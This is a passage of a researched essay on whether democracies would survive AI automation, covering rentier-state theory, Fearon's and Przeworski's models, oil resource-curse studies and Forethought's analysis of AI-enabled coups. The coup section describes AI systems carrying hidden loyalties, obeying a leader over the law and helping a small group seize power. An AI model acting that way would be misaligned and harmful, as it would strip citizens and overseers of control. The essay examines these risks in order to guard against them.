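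Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the political conclusion the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the population as a whole being necessary to the economy, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that changes. The essay compares John D. Rockefeller's Gilded Age fortune, which was about 2% of US GDP and equivalent to $600 billion at the time of writing, with Elon Musk's, which was then about $700 billion. Amodei refers readers to others for the detailed argument, so the essay is better evidence that the idea has spread than that it is right.

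Amodei treats military automation as a separate danger. He worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This could happen even in a country where most people still had jobs and paid taxes, and some critics of the pessimistic view consider it the more serious threat.

### Why democracies have lasted

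Von Knebel's review finds that democracy arose mainly because economic growth made societies more equal, rulers needed large armies, and employers needed educated workers. To explain why democracy has lasted, von Knebel notes that democracies have generally had stronger economies than dictatorships, won more of their wars, and made better use of information when circumstances changed.

Democracy could also decline without elites deciding to abolish it. If democracies spread because they outperformed their rivals, they could lose ground if AI removed that advantage. The Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy partly because no central office could process enough information. AI might make central planning easier, and a government with no concern for privacy could collect all the data in one place. AI could also make innovation and military strength depend less on a free and educated population.

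The evidence for these advantages is uneven. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%, but finds conflicting studies on whether democracies innovate more. There have also been too few democracies, over too short a period, to separate the possible causes with much confidence. And doing well against other countries is only one reason a democracy might last. Another, largely separate reason is that parties, judges and voters would resist a ruler trying to end it.

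Von Knebel concludes that the automation of labor and rising inequality are the greatest threats, and that military automation and cheaper repression contribute. Von Knebel gives less weight to fear of revolt because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air force to help remove Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. But gun ownership is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. The crowds that frightened British politicians in 1866 mattered because of their numbers and the disorder they could cause, neither of which depends on private gun ownership.

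Once a democracy begins to decline, there may be little time to stop it. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of democracies that had started to become more autocratic avoided breakdown. Prosperity made a decline less likely to start but gave no protection once it had. Rapid growth from AI could therefore help keep a healthy democracy stable without rescuing one already in trouble.

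### The argument step by step

These writers disagree about whether governments would become rich or poor, and about whether power would pass to rulers, companies or AI systems. But they share an argument with roughly six premises.

| Premise | Is it empirical? | Can existing evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful people keep or remove democratic checks mainly according to what they stand to gain or lose. | Partly; it is also a simplifying assumption about motives | Only indirectly, from what rulers do when their interests change |
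| 2. Citizens' taxes, work, military service and obedience are a large part of what they stand to lose. | Yes | Yes, from the history of taxation, armies and voting rights |
| 3. AI will be able to supply the revenue, force and administration instead. | Yes, as a forecast | Not yet, though AI's performance on paid work gives some indication |
| 4. Governments and companies will use AI in this way, and citizens will not own much of it. | Yes, as a forecast about political and commercial choices | Not yet |
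| 5. When a state needs its citizens less, democratic checks that already exist grow weaker. | Yes | Yes, by analogy with oil wealth and the decline of mass armies and organized labor |
| 6. Citizens will not secure other protections in time. | Only partly, because it depends on choices people have yet to make | No |

The conclusion is that elections, courts and legislatures would lose much of their power, even if nobody abolished them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all of them are true at about 26%. The premises are not independent, however, because a government that can replace its soldiers is more likely to do so, and the true figure could be considerably higher. Even 26% would be a serious risk for a country's own citizens, and probably too high for a foreign government about to give up its leverage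 in exchange for a promise.

Historical evidence can do the most to settle the dispute by testing the fifth premise. The pessimists have explained why powerful people might want to escape democratic checks, but they have said much less about what would happen to anyone who tried to remove those checks.

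## The case that established institutions would hold

Institutions can outlast the causes that created them. Governments introduced daylight saving time in the First World War to save coal, and many countries still change their clocks. Optimists can therefore accept most of the history behind the pessimistic view. Kings may well have called parliaments because they needed money, and elites may have extended the vote because they feared riots. But once citizens can vote, they and their representatives can decide how heavily to tax a new source of income and where the money goes, before a ruler can use it to govern without their support.

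If this is right, the survival of democratic checks depends heavily on whether they were in place before the new income arrived. Wiens and colleagues found no appreciable effect of resource dependence on the survival of democracies in their data. They point to Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had hard-won institutions before they discovered huge oil reserves. Today's established democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before they received income from AI.

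### What it costs to abolish a parliament

In the earlier tax example, once machines had cut citizens' taxable income to 20, the ruler refused to grant representation because it cost 5 and raised only 1.8. A ruler who already has a parliament would save the 5 and lose the 1.8 by closing it, but would also incur the removal cost. The ruler gains only if that cost is less than 3.2.

More generally, if citizens' taxable income is Y, representation raises 0.09Y, so the parliament survives whenever the removal cost is above 5 − 0.09Y. At an income of 100 this threshold is negative, so the ruler would keep the parliament even if closing it cost nothing. At an income of zero the threshold is 5, so in this example a parliament that would cost more than 5 to remove survives even the complete loss of citizens' taxes.

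Theories about why rulers first shared power mostly leave out how hard it is to remove democratic institutions, because those rulers had none to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson in effect treat removal as impossible when they assume that elites can never take back the vote. Whether democracy survives AI depends on how hard removal actually is and how much a ruler would gain from it.

That gain might also grow. Suppose AI brings the state another 100 a year, and the parliament spends 40 of it on things the ruler doesn't want. Abolition would then save 45 instead of 5, and only a removal cost above 43.2 would prevent it. Optimists are confident mainly because voters would control the new revenue, but that control also gives a ruler more reason to take it away from them.

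### Why losers accept defeat and winners hold another election

Much of what deters people from removing an established institution is how others would respond. Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing if everyone with the power to overturn it does better by keeping to its rules. No outside authority can make a government hold elections, so a lasting democracy probably has to be self-enforcing to some degree.

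In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin, where both sides can obey the result for purely selfish reasons. The losers do better to wait than to fight if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss. The winners have a reason to allow that toss, because the losers might fight if it were refused.

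Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns this idea into a simple condition. Let p be a party's chance of winning each election, q its chance of taking permanent control by force, and d the share of the country's wealth that a fight would destroy. The party prefers elections if p is at least (1 − d) × q. Suppose a fight would destroy 30% of the country's wealth, and one party has a 60% chance of winning it. That party accepts elections if it expects to win at least 42% of them. Its opponent accepts them if it expects to win at least 28%, so democracy is stable as long as the first party's chance of winning each election is between 42% and 72%.

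Fearon doesn't think this explains elections, since a coin toss or an agreed division of the spoils would keep the peace just as well. His own explanation builds on *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), where the main difficulty is coordination. A ruler can usually survive the anger of one group but not of all groups together, so citizens need to agree in advance on which acts they will all resist. Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Whigs and Tories, normally bitter rivals, united against James II. Parliament then wrote down limits that later kings could not break without everyone noticing.

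In Fearon's model, a ruler divides a sum of money each year, giving some to citizens and keeping the rest. Citizens see only what they receive themselves. Protesting is a burden, and it fails unless enough people join in. A citizen who gets nothing can't tell whether others have also gone without, so nobody protests and the ruler keeps everything. Regular elections solve this problem because everyone knows when the next one is due and can see if the ruler cancels it. The result also shows how many people are dissatisfied, and a ruler who loses but refuses to leave gives citizens a shared reason to protest at the same time.

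Suppose the sum is 100 a year, and the ruler values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Handing out 80 and keeping 20 every year is worth 200 to the ruler in total. Taking the whole 100 and losing office is worth only 100, so the ruler shares the money. If nobody could remove the ruler, taking everything every year would be worth 1,000.

In this model, it doesn't matter whether the 100 comes from taxes on wages or from data centers, because citizens' only leverage is their ability to protest in large numbers. If Fearon is right, a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would still have to hold elections, as long as those citizens could still bring it down. A bigger sum could make democracy safer, because citizens would have more to lose and would endure more to defend it.

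The model overstates citizens' willingness to resist, however, because it assumes they expect everyone's resistance to collapse if any of them stays home. In a country of millions, most people could reasonably leave the danger to others. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011), also considers a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. Such a faction may still step down if it has a good chance of winning a later one.

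### When both sides would still choose elections

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, asks how AI would change the value of elections to the people who might lose them. In this account, people are readier to accept defeat when their country is rich, incomes are fairly equal, they can move their assets out of a hostile government's reach, and excluding their opponents from power would take a lot of resources. Boix expects AI to make advanced economies richer and their assets more mobile, which would help democracy, but also to make incomes much less equal.

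Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in these countries is unlikely, partly because of the historical record. Democracies broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of the breakdowns were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000. Przeworski (2005) argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium* that this is because too much is at stake in developed countries to turn against democracy.

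Boix adds that an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, so they will put up with higher taxes rather than fight. This follows only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster with income than it does on the logarithmic scale used earlier. On that scale, a 30% tax lowers a person's utility by 0.36 whether they earn $20,000 or $20 million, so prosperity would not make the rich more tolerant of a given tax rate.

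The record is also less reassuring because ordinary people's work produced most of the wealth in these rich democracies, so we can't tell whether prosperity protected democracy by itself or because it depended on citizens. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, notes that the few rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters. That fits the second explanation, although a dictatorship that never became democratic is weak evidence of whether a democracy would fall.

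Elections may also help repair damage from AI. If automation hurts enough voters, politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to pay for retraining, redistribute income or restrict the technology. Boix calls this re-equilibration and expects it to work only if the shock is not too sudden and politicians still answer to voters. The second condition is already under strain in the United States, where the richest 0.01% of households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012.

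### Whether there would be time

The shock may not be too sudden. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

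The pace of automation matters for democracy because elections limit how often voters can respond. A country that votes every four years would hold about five elections if AI took twenty years to replace most workers, but might hold none if it took three. The rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute the argument that the transition will be slow, since the index measures what AI can do, not how quickly employers reorganize around it.

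Gradual change has a disadvantage too. Fearon warns that elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps too small to trigger a revolt, for example by banning one opponent, buying a newspaper or packing an electoral commission. A slow transition would give voters more chances to act, but it would be less obvious when to act. Automation may also move faster in policing than in other work. Regulation and political opposition can delay it in hospitals and law firms, but a government that wanted automated surveillance could exempt its police from the rules.

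### If AI lowered the removal cost as well

Pessimists have a strong reply to this. Closing a parliament is difficult mainly because officials may ignore the order, soldiers may refuse to clear the building, and crowds may fill the streets. These are largely the same people whose cooperation AI would make unnecessary. Closing a parliament would therefore become easier as the state's need for its citizens fell, and the difficulty could not be counted on to protect democracy once that need was gone.

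In the tax example, suppose that a ruler who tries to close the parliament gains 3.2 a year if the attempt succeeds and loses the equivalent of 50 a year if it fails. Any chance of failure above about 6% deters the ruler. If reliable surveillance and obedient machines cut that chance from 10% to 5%, the attempt becomes worthwhile, even though nothing about taxes has changed.

Przeworski's theory has the same weakness. An election result discourages the losers from fighting partly because it is a rough count of how many people would be on each side of a fight. Przeworski accepts that the result stops being such a count when the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". Under Fearon's condition, if automated weapons gave one party a 95% chance of winning a fight that destroyed only 5% of the country's wealth, that party would accept elections only if it expected to win at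 least about 90% of them.

Boix also foresees fully robotized police, and governments that know enough about their opponents to repress them selectively. He expects countries with robust institutions to outlaw such abuses in advance. That may well happen, but legislators would have to act while people can still enforce the law against the government.

It is uncertain how completely AI could replace officials. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) deny that even artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". But a ruler would need to replace only enough of the people whose refusal could defeat an attempt to override democratic checks.

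### Courts, states, rival elites and habits

Some obstacles to removing democratic checks don't depend on crowds and soldiers. Courts can rule against a government, and states or provinces in a federal country have their own officials, police and budgets. But the legal scholar Levinson (2011) asks why anyone should expect such institutions to be more stable than the commitments they are supposed to protect. A ruler who can break a promise to hold elections may also be able to ignore a judge who tries to enforce it.

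One argument is that a court ruling makes a breach of the constitution public and hard to dispute. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that a lasting constitution gives citizens clear points around which to coordinate and limits what anyone stands to lose in politics. Fearon likewise thinks that independent courts and electoral commissions can organize opposition to a gradual takeover. But this works only if the people they organize have power. After full automation, those people might be state governors, military commanders and the owners of AI companies instead of protesting voters.

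These rival elites would have good reasons to restrain a ruler. A company owner who helped one president escape the courts could have no legal protection if the next president tried to seize the company. But the elites might want to protect only themselves. Britain had a powerful Parliament and independent judges long before most adults could vote, so an agreement among elites could preserve horizontal checks, such as courts and legislatures, while letting vertical ones, such as elections, decay.

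Elites can also turn against the system when the stakes are too high. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes how eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded after the 1860 election because they saw Abraham Lincoln's victory as a threat to their slave economy. The powers they held under the federal system helped them organize secession. If control of the government brought control of most of the country's income, losing an election could again seem intolerable.

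The habit of following the law may be harder for a ruler to overcome. Przeworski found in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) that a country that has changed its government peacefully once is much more likely to do so again in later elections. This is more reassuring for old democracies than for new ones. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that half of all democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years.

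Even a long habit of transferring power peacefully does not guarantee that it will continue. Przeworski later estimated that America's income or its record of peaceful transfers put the risk of democratic collapse or major constitutional irregularities at around one in a billion. Yet in 2020 the losing candidate refused to accept the result. The winner still took office, partly because judges and election officials of both parties did their jobs as usual. AI systems that took over their work would not automatically have the same habits. Whoever built and controlled those systems would have to decide whether the systems should refuse an unlawful order.

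## The case that control of AI matters more than the source of revenue

A country could fund its government entirely by taxing AI companies while its soldiers, police and judges are still people. In another country, nearly everyone could have a job and pay income tax while the army and police are machines that obey the president. Drago and Laine's warning sign, heavy dependence on taxing AI companies, would appear only in the country with human soldiers. Yet the president with the machines could probably close a legislature more easily.

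Some researchers worry less about where a government gets its income than about whether a few people can use force and run the state without anyone else's help. They generally accept that citizens will lose leverage as machines replace their labor, and that this loss makes it easier to concentrate power.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, responds to the argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. He calls the response "very rough" notes after a couple of days' work, so it is better read as a set of objections than as a finished theory.

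Davidson agrees that human wages would end but points out that the machines' owners would receive the income. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep adding copies until competition pushed those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. People would therefore still have most of the money, though a small fraction of them would own nearly all of it.

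Davidson applies similar reasoning to the state. Presidents and company heads have formal authority over the most important institutions. If their AI systems did what they wanted, they could ask for honest advice about whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. This could change if the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. Davidson guesses that if researchers solve that problem, disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes include no calculation for that figure.

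In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit doubts that formal power would remain real. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend the money. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. On that reading, the kings' formal powers became empty only after their opponents had beaten them by force, which supports the view that control of force matters most.

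Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had not really made. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight this.

Davidson's objections shouldn't reassure ordinary voters, who would have lost their say whether a few dozen people held power or nobody did. But if some people did remain in charge, rules about what they could order AI systems to do would be more useful than trying to keep human labor valuable. Davidson also thinks such rules are more urgent, because people could respond to a gradual decline as it happened, but might not notice a seizure of power until it was too late.

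### Taking power without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A general needs officers to pass on the orders, soldiers to carry them out and the rest of the army to stand aside. Afterwards, the new ruler needs officials to run the country. Any of these people can refuse, warn the government or demand something in return. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings.

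Few of these people need to fight. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because thousands of others did not stop them. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too.

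Obedient AI could make this loyalty irrelevant. A head of state might insist on systems that put the leader's orders first, perhaps while the military was rushing to deploy them in a crisis. Designers might tell the systems to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A company executive might build in a hidden loyalty that the military's tests missed. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to outmaneuver everyone else. None of these routes requires automating the whole army, since a small force can be enough if others don't intervene.

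Copies of the same AI system are also likely to make the same decision. Suppose a president needs ten commanders to obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about one in a thousand. If ten units instead run copies of one system that has a 50% chance of obeying, that chance rises to 50%. Human commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent either, but a president can rarely win them all over at once.

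Forethought recommends that militaries develop their systems using AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person should control enough of them to stage a coup. How much this helps depends on what the other systems do if one joins a coup. Suppose three suppliers' systems each have a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order, independently of the others. If a coup needs all three, its chance of success is 0.1%. If any one is enough because the other two stand by, the chance is about 27%, which is worse than the 10% with a single supplier. Some of the systems, or some people, would therefore have to resist a coup rather than just refuse to join it.

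Other proposed safeguards include training AI systems to follow the law, having outside auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and giving legislatures the technical staff to oversee AI projects. A determined president could remove some of these. But Forethought argues that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent many attempts.

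Safeguards against one danger can make another worse. In her post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says that some researchers mainly fear the head of an AI company taking over, while others mainly fear a head of state doing so. Closer government supervision could stop a company head from taking over but give officials more control over the AI. Putting all advanced AI development into one national project, as some people have proposed for security reasons, would be an extreme case of this.

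The argument concerns AI much more capable than anything available when Forethought published it in April 2025, and robots that could fully replace soldiers. The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) points out that autonomous forces would still need maintenance, supplies and organization. It suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. That number is a better guide to the risk of a coup than the share of revenue that comes from AI. If a robot army needed 5,000 technicians, they could still refuse to help, though a ruler could select and reward them much more carefully than a million conscripts.

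### What would replace citizens as a constraint?

A government that no longer needed workers would still need chips, data centers and AI models. Their suppliers could withhold them, just as workers can strike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through the interfaces that connect models to other software. Carvalho warns that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to systems it relied on. A few boards of directors could organize such a cutoff much more easily than millions of workers could organize a strike, because each worker has to risk a job and trust the others to do the same.

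The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire, but voters blame the government if the economy does badly, so officials have a reason to favor companies even if no company asks for it. AI companies could have a stronger version of this advantage, because they might both supply a large part of the government's revenue and do much of its administration.

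Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, expects that governments funded mostly by AI companies would cater mainly to them, even if elections continued. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already fail to restrain economic power, and quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that American voters "were powerless against owners". This claim is too strong, because an elected Congress passed the antitrust law that the Supreme Court used to break up Standard Oil in 1911. But the voters who elected that Congress were also workers whom the economy needed, so the case doesn't show that voters could restrain AI companies with their votes alone.

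The companies' leverage would also have limits. A government can send police into a data center on its own territory, but not into a chip factory in Taiwan. A foreign chip maker's refusal to sell would take effect slowly, because the government could keep using the chips it already had. A company that ran the government's AI systems on its own computers could cut them off immediately, but the government could protect itself by keeping its own copies of the models and enough machines to run them. Carvalho expects security concerns to turn the largest AI companies into public-private partnerships within the security state. Their owners might then have little ability to resist the government, or the companies and the government might become hard to tell apart.

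Even owners with leverage would have little reason to use it to protect democracy. Like other elites, they might defend the courts and legislature that protected their property while letting elections decay. The Republic of Venice kept its rulers in check for centuries without being a democracy. Its nobles elected the doge, the head of state, and used councils and rules to keep him from becoming a monarch, while most Venetians had no vote.

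People and companies also use different methods to influence governments. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience and public opinion among the people's checks on the state. Companies can lobby, make political donations and use their control of privatized infrastructure such as cloud computing. Protest needs many people to be effective, but a company's leaders can threaten to withdraw a cloud service without consulting anyone else.

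Making everyone an owner might solve part of this problem. In the notes, Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision each year. But Kulveit replies that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Another commenter adds that people who can still earn wages can recover from losing their savings, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Universal ownership could give citizens a larger share of the gains and more money for politics, but it would not protect them if a ruler with an obedient army decided to confiscate their shares.

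### One process or two dangers?

Pessimists can reply that losing leverage and losing power to a coup are stages of the same process, because people with nothing left to withhold can't reverse a seizure of power. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920 and the German government fled, a general strike and officials' refusal to cooperate helped defeat the coup within days. Workers and officials could not have done this if machines had already replaced them.

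This reply helps answer a fair demand in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Pessimists argue that those corrections depend on people whom the economy and the state still need. 80,000 Hours likewise expects economic changes, seizures of power and interference with what people know to reinforce each other. Forethought itself says coups could become more likely partly because the state would no longer depend on citizens' taxes, which would weaken people's ability to resist.

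Some invented probabilities show how obedient automated forces and the loss of economic leverage combine. Suppose automated forces have a 50% chance of obeying an order to seize power. The public has an 80% chance of reversing the seizure while the economy needs people's work, but only a 20% chance once it doesn't. The chance of a lasting coup then rises from 10% to 40%. If safeguards reduce the chance of obedience to 5%, the figures are 1% and 4%. Losing economic leverage makes a lasting coup four times as likely in either case, but the safeguards cut the risk to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A ruler would probably also be less likely to attempt a coup with a 4% chance of success than one with a 40% chance.

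However, someone with secret control of military AI could stage a coup while most people still had jobs and the leverage that comes with them. The order in which automation reached different parts of society would matter a great deal. If it reached offices and factories long before the army, a ruler would still have to persuade human soldiers to fire on the unemployed. A ruler whose army was automated first could use machines to clear strikers from the streets, but would still need people to do the strikers' jobs.

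## What oil wealth has done to democracies

No government has yet ruled with machine soldiers, but many have used oil revenue to fund themselves without taxing their people's work. Oil-producing countries are therefore the best historical test of whether democratic checks weaken when a state needs its citizens less. They test only the effect of needing citizens' taxes less, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

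Most of the research is about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. Even with a clear answer, we would learn little about Canada or Germany, which are already democracies. The relevant question for them is whether a democracy is more likely to fall if it comes to depend on oil revenue, and very few democracies have come to depend on it.

### Oil and dictatorships

The political scientist Michael Ross began the statistical debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared countries from 1966 to 1997. Those with large fuel exports relative to their economies scored lower on democracy five years later, even after Ross allowed for income, religion and region.

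But oil states differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure. Haber and Menaldo (2007) pointed out in an early draft of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that comparisons between the two groups assume that Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. If Venezuela's colonial history made it both less democratic and more reliant on oil, the effects of that history would look like effects of oil.

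Country fixed effects are a statistical method for dealing with this problem. They give each country its own baseline, so the analysis looks only at whether a country becomes more or less democratic than its own baseline when its oil income changes. Geography, colonial history and anything else that stays constant can't then distort the result. A made-up example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose two neighbors have these democracy scores out of 100 before and after one of them finds oil:

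| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country without oil | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Country that finds oil | 20 | 30 | +10 |

Comparing the two countries afterward suggests that oil lowers a country's democracy score by 50 points, while comparing the oil country with its own past suggests that oil raises the score by 10. Comparing how much each country's score changed suggests that oil lowers it by 20, provided that the oil country would otherwise have improved as fast as its neighbor.

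In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used fixed effects and data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their estimates greater reliance was associated with less authoritarianism. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. Eight showed the pattern that the resource curse predicts, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

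Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis compares oil states only with their own pasts. Most of the world became more democratic after the 1970s. Oil states did too, but much less, and such a comparison would miss that gap. The objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's larger statistical models, which included countries without oil and allowed for worldwide trends.

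Andersen and Ross criticize those models on different grounds, arguing that most of the two centuries of data come from before oil could have mattered. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the oil rent from poorer producing countries until governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the nationalizations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

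Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model, letting the effect of oil change after 1980, and found that higher oil income was associated with less democracy in the later period. The raw rates of transition to democracy also diverged after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without oil and 1.6% for oil producers. At those later rates, a country would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic within 20 years without oil, and a 27% chance with it.

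The size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the change. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross also accept that they can't prove nationalization was the cause. Still, the timing fits theories of the rentier state, since oil began to matter politically at about the time rulers got control of the money.

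Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually drop any year for which a country's figures are incomplete. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall instead filled each gap with several plausible values, estimated from the rest of the data, and combined the results. Haber and Menaldo's finding that oil might help democracy disappeared, while Andersen and Ross's finding that oil harmed democracy after 1980 remained. The same method greatly weakened Ross's original 2001 finding, which was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for differences between regions.

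Lall's corrections require a lot of guesswork, however. One of Haber and Menaldo's tests used 1,132 observations from 18 countries, and Lall's version used 17,206, so nearly all its figures for governments' reliance on resource revenue were estimates. But several methods now give results in the same direction, which makes it likely that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980.

### Whether oil brings democracies down

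Wiens and colleagues estimated the effect of oil separately for autocracies and democracies, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Their model predicts whether a country will be a democracy in a given year from its form of government and its oil income as a share of GDP in the previous year. The coefficient on oil is −6.56 for autocracies. For democracies, an offsetting term of +5.94 brings it to −0.62, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

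These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. If oil income rises by 10% of GDP, the odds that an autocracy will be a democracy the next year fall by nearly half, because e^(−0.656) is about 0.52. The odds that a democracy will remain one fall by only 6%. A typical democracy in the data has a 99% chance of lasting another year as a democracy, and the extra oil income would reduce that to 98.9%.

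Wiens and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis that includes coal, gas and metals and starts in 1901. In an autocracy like Egypt, where resource income is around 5% of GDP, doubling that income cuts the country's chance of being a democracy the next year by 24%, for example from 5% to 3.8%. In an autocracy like Saudi Arabia, which depends on oil far more, doubling it cuts the chance by 72%. They found no appreciable effect of such increases on democracies.

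The estimate for democracies is imprecise, so this result is less reassuring than it seems. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the estimates for autocracies and democracies as independent, gives a plausible range of about −3.5 to +2.2. If a typical democracy's oil income rose from nothing to 25% of GDP, the central estimate of −0.62 implies that its chance of breaking down within 30 years would rise from 26% to 30%. At the bottom of the range, the chance would rise to 51%.

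The wide range matters most for democracies that depend heavily on oil, because there have been so few of them. All of Wiens and colleagues' examples of highly dependent countries, such as Kuwait, Qatar and Equatorial Guinea, are autocracies. They note that the most dependent democracy is Norway, where resource income averaged 7.3% of GDP, so their results for highly dependent democracies don't describe any real country. They seem to overlook Venezuela, which held competitive elections for decades while living largely on oil, and Timor-Leste, which became independent four years before the data end. Adding them would still leave only a handful of cases.

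Wiens and colleagues also left out country fixed effects. With a yes-or-no outcome, that method discards every country whose form of government never changed, which would have removed 58 lasting autocracies and 25 lasting democracies, half of the sample. They used an alternative that keeps those countries but assumes that countries' unmeasured traits are unrelated to their oil income. A statistical test found no systematic difference between the two methods' estimates. Even so, the result lacks the protection against misleading comparisons that Haber and Menaldo thought essential.

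Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, use country fixed effects to study 131 countries between 1962 and 2009. They measure windfalls by changes in the world price of each country's main export commodity, which few governments can influence. Their measure of democracy runs from −10 to +10, so it can detect partial changes. Higher prices made autocracies more autocratic, especially those not yet firmly established. In Kazakhstan, for example, the price of oil doubled over three years, and in 2002 the president introduced strict new rules for political parties. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 the following year.

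Caselli and Tesei found that commodity windfalls had no effect on democracies. But in many of those democracies, the main commodity brings in very little relative to the size of the economy. In their main sample, they count a rise in the price of pig iron as a windfall for Japan, and a rise in the price of maize as one for the United States. Nobody would expect either to threaten democracy, so including such cases makes it harder to tell what would happen to a democracy that depended on its windfall.

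*Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) lists several researchers, including Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who also found that countries were less likely to suffer the political resource curse if they were already democratic.

Kevin Morrison (2009) went further and argued that oil revenue makes democracies more stable. A democratic government with outside income can lower taxes on the rich, who might otherwise support a coup, while a dictator can spend the money on the poor, who might otherwise revolt. If AI revenue had the same effect, wealthy owners would have less reason to turn against elections. But Morrison's analysis left out 79% of the eligible observations because of missing data. When Lall filled the gaps and looked at democracies alone, revenue from state-owned companies, the main form of oil revenue, made them slightly less stable. That estimate barely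 met the loosest usual standard for statistical significance.

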